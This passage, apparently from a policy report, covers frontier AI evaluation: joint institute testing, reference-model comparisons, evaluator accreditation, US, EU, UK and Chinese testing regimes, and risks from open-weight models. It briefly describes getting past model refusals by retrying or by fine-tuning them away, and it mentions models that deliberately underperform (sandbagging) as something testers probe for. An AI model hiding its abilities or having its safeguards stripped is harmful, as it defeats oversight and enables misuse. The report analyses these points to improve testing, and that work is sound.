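| Appia specifications | Appia's members | Criteria for assessing models, systems and processes | Announced June 2026 |

None of these supplies a common set of tasks for dangerous capabilities. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that developers give their private tests to outside organisations, which could run them on more companies' models without revealing the tasks. This would make good use of existing tests, but a developer may have tuned its own model on the test it contributes, so the outside organisation should leave that model out of the comparison or test it on new tasks.

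### Joint tests by government institutes

Members of the network have tried out common methods in joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, which tested safeguards and tendencies more than capability.

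The July 2025 exercise tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the aim was to align the institutes' methods. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, so a US-led body would need to arrange its own comparisons with the other institutes.

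Disagreements in such an exercise are useful because they show where the written instructions leave a choice open. The network's guide explains how two careful teams could get different scores for what appears to be the same model. Companies that host a model may store its parameters less precisely or limit how much text it can read, so the teams may be testing different systems under the same name. The model's answers can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, partly because of how the host groups requests. If another AI model marks open-ended answers, the teams may also choose different models for the marking or give them different instructions. NAAIMES therefore recommends recording the host, settings and exact version of the code, and checking a sample of the automated marks against human ones.

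The institutes still have to decide how much of this to publish. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold biological and cyber datasets, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Another team needs those datasets to repeat the test, so a common method must include a secure way for institutes to exchange them. The network plans to write more guidance, especially on agents.

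### Comparing laboratories with a reference model

Even laboratories that follow the same text will make some different choices. One way to measure the effect is to have them all test the same reference model alongside their own. Suppose two laboratories get these results:

| | Reference model | Laboratory's own new model | Gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory H | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
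| Laboratory K | 52% | 66% | 14 points |

Laboratory K's model leads by 6 points on the raw scores. But Laboratory K scored the reference model 12 points higher than Laboratory H did, perhaps because it used a better harness or a more generous marker. If this difference adds 12 points to every score at Laboratory K, its model would have scored 54% at Laboratory H, 6 points below Laboratory H's own model.

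That conclusion depends on each laboratory shifting every model's score by the same number of points. If Laboratory K instead raised every score by the same proportion, its model would have scored about 51% at Laboratory H and would trail by 9 points. The order could also reverse if Laboratory K's harness stores notes that the reference model needs and K's own model does not. The harness would then have raised the reference score by 12 points without helping K's model, which would in fact lead by 6 points.

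The best check is for each laboratory to test the other's model. If Laboratory H gets about 54% for K's model, the simple correction works. Where developers won't allow this, the laboratories can both test several reference models. If their scores differ by 12 points on one model and by 2 points on another, no single correction will work.

Chance also affects the corrected 6-point gap. If each of the four scores comes from fifty independent tasks, the gap's margin of error is about 27 points. Reducing that to 6 points would take roughly 1,000 tasks per score. A reference model is therefore more useful for detecting large differences between laboratories than for ranking two similar models.

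An open-weight model is a natural choice for the reference model because every laboratory can run the same file with the same precision and text limit. It should be roughly as capable as the new models, because a laboratory can't use a model that scores 2% to detect that its set-up lowers scores by 12 points.

A developer that wants its new model to look impressive also has a reason to run the reference model badly. The testing body should therefore publish an expected range for the reference score, and require any laboratory whose result falls outside it to find the cause before testing anything else. METR did something similar when it changed its tasks and software. OpenAI notes that METR reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

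### Accrediting evaluators

Certification means that an evaluator confirms that a product meets a standard. Accreditation means that an authority confirms that the evaluator is competent to do so.

Biometrics offers a precedent. The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess three categories of high-risk biometric AI, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A similar service from the British Standards Institution (BSI) is still a pilot. As of October 2026, neither had announced the official designation it would need to issue certificates required by the EU AI Act. BSI also tests finished products based on language models for qualities such as correct answers and toxic language, but a company could pass that test without anyone checking whether its model can attack a computer.

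Accreditation for frontier testing should be granted separately for each kind of test. An evaluator might qualify to run question sets, but not simulated networks or trials with people. To run simulated networks, it would have to show that its machines are sealed and that it can stop a run. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to involve people with advanced degrees and practical laboratory experience. The evaluator's independence also matters, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

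The authority should also check whether the evaluator gets the right results. It could send every applicant the same models without naming them, as happens in other fields of laboratory testing. Suppose ten evaluators test the reference model and get an average of 46%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A common rule is to accept results within two standard deviations of the average, here 38% to 54%. Laboratories H and K, which got 40% and 52%, would both pass.

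Two accredited evaluators could therefore differ by up to 16 points on the same model. Accreditation would exclude poor laboratories, but the remaining laboratories would still need the reference model because their scores would not be interchangeable.

Evaluators can also all agree on a wrong result. NAAIMES recommends using established testing software, such as Inspect or Moonshot, which reduces accidental differences between laboratories. But if all ten evaluators use the same software, they will share any fault in it. The authority could partly guard against this by including a model that it has trained to perform below its ability on certain tasks. An evaluator that reports the low score without noticing anything odd would have to improve its methods before testing real models.

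Accreditation matters little if developers can choose whether to use outside assessors. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use them "where appropriate", to confirm results or to add independent methods and expertise.

### The risk of standardising too early

Early standards may lock in immature methods. OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots, with an evaluator asking a question and judging the model's answer. A standard written then might not have covered agents that work for hours with tools. A fixed token budget would also have become outdated. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher budget. A developer that followed the old standard exactly could have missed much of what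 its model could do.

Waiting has a drawback too, because in the meantime each developer chooses its own method and outsiders can't compare the results. Formal standards also take a long time. NIST announced its project to speed them up in March 2025, and sixteen months later its text on testing was still an outline. If the field doesn't start until its methods are mature, it may wait several more years for a standard.

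Reporting is the safest part of testing to standardise first. A rule that testers must disclose the harness and budget they used stays useful when these change, and the disclosures help show which methods work. Rules for marking can follow, since a program that checks for a secret string is unlikely to become outdated soon.

Elicitation is less settled, so a standard should set minimums that testers are free to exceed. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test with Codex. Testers should be able to use a better method if they explain the change and also run the old method on the reference model. The rules for agent tests are the most likely to become outdated, so they could be set to expire after a year unless the body renews them.

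## How national governments test, and what makes a standard national

A "national standard" for testing AI can mean a voluntary measurement method that a national institute publishes. It can also mean a legal duty, such as a statutory requirement that developers test their models and report the results. In its strongest sense, it means a test that a model must pass before anyone may sell it in the country.

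NIST could publish instructions for building and running the test with fifty servers. Congress could require every frontier developer to run the test and disclose the score. Or the government could ban the sale of any model that breaks into more than 17 of the servers. Hassabis's plan starts with a method and ends with a ban on models that fail. As of December 2026, the United States has draft methods and some duties in state law, and the federal government has blocked models without citing any public test.

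Some officials would prefer NIST to stick to methods. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, complained that the Biden administration had turned NIST into a safety evaluation agency. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he wanted it to define what a good evaluation looks like and leave industry to run the evaluations. NIST still does this kind of work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. (Uplift is the extra help a model gives people, which the biology trial with novices tried to measure. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump has told agencies to use instead of "AI".)

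### The American testing centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced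 safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies could take part.

Outsiders can't judge most of this work. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reports had not resumed by November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre without a permanent leader. The White House had removed one director in April after four days in the job, his successor had resigned within months, and NIST's head was running the centre as well as NIST.

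The centre is also small. Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, including part of a government loan, and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

A larger budget would not by itself give CAISI more influence. Transformer points out that neither federal agencies nor developers are legally obliged to act on CAISI's findings. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government blocked them in June, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. The main participants in that decision were presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

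In the autumn the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

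Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Both could be right. Closer contact might have made CAISI's results count for more in June, but it also makes interference easier, and outsiders are less likely to notice it while the centre's reports remain unpublished.

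### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gives the most consequential cyber test to the security agencies, with NIST's parent department in a consulting role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency therefore both sets the threshold and applies it.

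The other was a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to these partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public release. But "up to 30 days" also permits a single day, so the order has the same weakness as Hassabis's proposal.

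The order defines a "covered" model by its cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISSI could still test it under a voluntary agreement.

Under its own terms, the order also cannot be used as a basis for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The government still has other powers, and later in June it used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, as described earlier. During the two and a half weeks of the freeze, Anthropic had to meet a condition for market access with no published method for doing so.

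### The unpublished framework

An official told Axios that the White House had completed the framework by its August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went through the text with industry. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

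The government has good reasons to keep the cyber tasks secret. Developers could train on published tasks, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. These reasons are much weaker for the rest of the framework, which Axios expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property, and protection against cyber attacks and dishonest insiders. The government could publish most such rules without revealing the tasks.

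Secrecy also puts companies outside the process at a disadvantage. A start-up can't tell whether its next model is likely to be covered or what a review would require, while a rival that has read the framework can plan its release accordingly. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasons for any result.

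The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. It also proposes that federally funded research centres, which already work in secure facilities, act as outside assessors of the classified evaluations. The public still would not see the results, but someone outside the deciding agencies would have a chance to catch mistakes.

### The White House accord

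On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though the signatories accept that it could later become law. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the government but no commitments under the accord, because its chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

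On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

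The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will also be internal to each company. An auditor could confirm that two companies each follow their own rules, even if one calls a model dangerous at 17 servers and the other at 40. The accord is closer to a promise to keep good records than to a common capability test. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

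### State duties and federal bills

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so developers' main legal duties in the US come from state law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, in addition to the safety framework and risk summaries described earlier. It does not prescribe a test, set a pass mark or give the state access to the model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. A developer can meet such requirements with a weak test, as long as it follows its own published framework and describes the results honestly.

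Other states have found it hard to go further. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the change removed many important testing requirements.

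The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

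In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). According to Transformer, the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorised $100 million for it and had it license the auditors. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored its recommendations.

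The three-year freeze met strong opposition, including a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He is right about capability testing, because most of a state's tests would become useless within three years and the freeze would prevent the state from writing new ones.

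Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The original text would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan released an outline that replaces this ban with minimum requirements and would let stricter state laws stand. She has not released the full text.

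A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the testing centre's role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish but would not require anyone to follow its advice.

Any of these bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still move faster than Congress.

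Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, particularly for small firms. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Both positions have some merit when applied to testing. If ten states wrote their own hacking tests, developers would have to prepare ten harnesses and give ten testers models with their refusals turned off. Ten publication requirements would be much less burdensome, because one detailed report could satisfy most of them.

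A floor would also be hard to apply to test scores. Suppose federal law allowed a model to break into up to 17 of 50 test servers, and a state allowed only 10 of 50 on its own set. The state's lower limit could still let more dangerous models pass if its servers were much harder to break into. A court couldn't tell which law was more protective without linking the two tests. Congress could avoid this by requiring one method for measuring capabilities and leaving states free to demand more disclosure, stronger safeguards or a lower limit on the same scale.

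### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AISI, like CAISI, tests by agreement and can't order a developer to cooperate. But it has published far more, including the results and the incident report discussed in earlier sections. It also seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several found by AISI and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

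Because AISI depends on agreements for access to models, it was vulnerable when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from it until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to some American organisations.

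The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British testers still have no right to access the models, so another request from Washington could block them again.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

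A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn, so the legal duty can become a condition of market access. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they should use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

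China comes closest to requiring AI models to pass a test before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers must complete a security assessment and register any public service capable of influencing public opinion. A technical document from 2024 calls for testing with at least 1,000 questions, with at least 90% of the answers judged acceptable. The questions mainly concern forbidden content, discrimination and similar problems, so they test safeguards and tendencies rather than capabilities, and a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

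| | Who tests | What is compulsory | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | CAISSI by agreement; security agencies for cyber | No general duty to test | Draft methods, but not the framework or recent model reports |
| California | Developers | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Those documents |
| Britain | AISI by agreement | Nothing | Some results and methods |
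| European Union | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Summaries in some cases |
| China | Providers, with government review | Assessment and registration of many public services | Lists of registered services |

These arrangements check for different things, so a favourable result in one country may do little to settle another's concerns. The Commission could not tell from a model's registration in China whether the model could attack a power station, nor could Chinese officials tell from a clean AISI report whether it produces content they forbid.

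### Accepting another country's results

If five governments each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, the reviews would take five months. Testing at the same time would be faster, but five organisations would still each have a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If each review carried a 2% chance of a serious leak or escape, the chance of at least one would be almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵).

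Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results, would avoid much of this duplication without requiring them to agree on what is safe. Suppose Britain and the United States both trust a finding that a model breaks into 30% of the fifty servers. If Britain's limit were 34% and the United States' limit were 20%, Britain would allow the model and the United States would not.

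Before accepting a foreign score, a country would need to know that the testers used the same version of the model that its own citizens will get, apart from any refusals the testers switched off. It would also need a test report of the kind described in the previous section, and evidence that the testing laboratory is competent, which results on a reference model could partly provide. The country should be able to repeat part of the test, which requires access to the model and the tasks.

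A secret test makes most of these checks impossible. If the NSA shares only whether a model is covered, a foreign government gets a verdict without a score. Suppose both countries use equivalent tests but draw their lines in different places, and Britain's limit is 34%:

| Secret American line | American verdict | What Britain can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not covered | The model is below Britain's limit |
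| 20% | Covered | Unclear |
| 50% | Not covered | Unclear |
| 50% | Covered | The model is above Britain's limit |

If Britain doesn't know what threshold the United States uses, it can't draw a conclusion from an American pass or fail. It also may not know whether the two countries' tests are equivalent.

Allies could solve part of this problem by letting cleared staff inspect the tasks and watch some runs. Britain might get this access because it already exchanges intelligence with the United States, and Transformer reports that CAISI and AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. For countries without close security ties, the NSA could publish several open-weight models' scores on its secret test. Other institutes could then run the same models on their own tests and estimate how the two scales compare, without seeing the American tasks. The published scores would still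 reveal roughly how hard the test is, which the NSA may want to hide.

The September request to withhold models shows why trusting a partner's laboratory isn't enough. While the request applied, AISI could not count on testing new American models before release, and CAISI had stopped publishing its reports three months before the request. Unless the Americans shared their results privately, Britain could not rely on either country's measurements.

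Politics may be a bigger obstacle than method. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards in September, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration has also told the American centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. But this could be an argument for recognition, since American developers would face fewer foreign tests if other governments trusted the American one. To get that trust, the United States would have to show other governments more of how it tests.

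Countries could start by accepting each other's test results when the methods are published and the model scores far from any limit for dangerous capability, where small differences between laboratories don't matter. A country would still retest models that score close to its own limit, and models that its citizens will use with more powerful tools than the foreign laboratory used in its tests.

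## Testing models whose weights are published

Most of the procedure so far assumes that a developer can still act after releasing a model. If customers use the model to break into websites, the developer can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the product. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this, so the test before release has to cover more.

### What changes when anyone can download a model

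Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, because people who have downloaded them can keep them and pass them on. A testing body can withdraw its pass when someone finds a mistake, but that won't remove the copies people already have. The developer can stage the release only by offering the model as a service before it publishes the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July.

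The safeguards are also easy to avoid. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's machines, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. Refusals are part of the weights, but a user can train them away. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of doing this at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

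Once a model's weights are published, other people can make it more capable by training it on hacking tasks or building a better harness. A better harness alone can raise a model's scores substantially, as it did with Astra, and a harness invented in 2028 may work with weights from 2026.

Providers also can't watch what users do. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models in August. Most of those models were Chinese. Such figures leave out people who run a model on their own machines. The House committees also cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those reports suggest that criminals already use such models, but they don't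 show how much the model added to what this attacker could have done without it.

### Testing what a model could become

A tester therefore has to estimate what the model could do after a capable user modifies it. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before it published two open-weight models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general.

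In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

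Testing only the release version of a model can be misleading. On one biology test made up of long-form questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI based its verdict on a comparison with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. The modified biology model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. The hacking version also scored below o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, and the company published the model.

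This is a much better test than counting refusals, but its verdict is only as reliable as the earlier one on o3. An attacker with more money, or with training methods from 2027, might also get further. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own best training methods. An outside body with less skill at fine-tuning would get lower scores and might clear a model that an expert attacker could make dangerous. It could have the developer do the training and check the work, or treat its own result as a lower bound.

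Comparing a model with other open models, as OpenAI did, also requires care. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. But a rule based only on added risk would fail over time. If a body allowed any release that scored no more than 3 points above the best open model available, ten developers could each add 3 points in turn. Every release would pass, yet the best open model would score 30 points higher. The body can prevent this by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with its High level.

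Testing a model after modifying it can change the decision. In the fifty-server example, a model passes if it breaks into no more than 34% of the servers. A model that breaks into 28% as delivered and 40% after fine-tuning could pass as a hosted service that doesn't let customers fine-tune it, but fail as a download. A closed model that exceeds the limit may still reach the market if its safeguards are adequate, but an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards that its users can remove, so it has to stay within the limit even after modification. If it doesn't, the developer can still sell access to it and keep the weights private.

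### What openness gives testers

Published weights remove many of the access problems that outside testers have with closed models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines it chose itself, so it didn't need to send its hidden tasks to DeepSeek. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same file and repeat a test, even years later, because the developer can't change or withdraw it. Testers don't need the developer's consent, and they can also look at the calculations inside the model or train it on practice tasks to see whether it was holding back. AISI says some safety research requires the weights, including part of its own work on transparency.

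CAISI used this freedom to check DeepSeek's claims. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, two of them held-out, it was level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

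CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is fairly easy. CAISI's results fit that explanation, but V4 Pro may just be worse at the skills the private tests measure.

But testers gain these advantages only when the weights are published, and by then the release can't be undone. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while its weights were still private, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. A standards body should therefore ask for the weights, or at least for fine-tuning access, before publication. Developers of closed models have good reason to resist this, but a developer that plans to publish the weights in a few weeks has much less to lose, as long as the tester doesn't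 leak them early.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to attack hospitals in April and open-weight models take six months to match it, hospitals have until October to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with that ability and no safeguards. Epoch AI has put the overall lag at about four months. In cybersecurity, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is shorter than the 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

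AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company. The table also includes CAISI's and the developer's own results for V4 Pro.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
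| Simulated attack on a company | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |

V4 Pro is thus two, five or eight months behind, depending on the test. On the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. A regulator who plans around a single figure for the lag could be wrong by six months.

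AISI's comparison gives each model the same number of tokens, so it doesn't account for differences in price. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, though the extra runs would help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

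*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. (If the tasks are a random sample, zero out of 41 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.) On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

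But K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, K3 still got less far than the April version of Mythos Preview, which reached step 22. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the first success than the average, and by that measure the lag was unusually short. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

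An older evaluation shows that the gap also varies by field. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on general knowledge (89.3% against 89.8% on MMLU-Pro) but was far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40.0% against 73.5%). The Chinese models have caught up on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. The later V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

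Newer estimates differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The House committees cite an American developer, presumably a competitor of Zhipu, that found Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, five months after Mythos Preview appeared. According to the committees, NIST found only that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

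### Open models and the White House framework

The federal government's August 2026 framework for voluntary cyber tests exempted open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Officials told developers about the exemption on 4 August, Reuters reported in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. It also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

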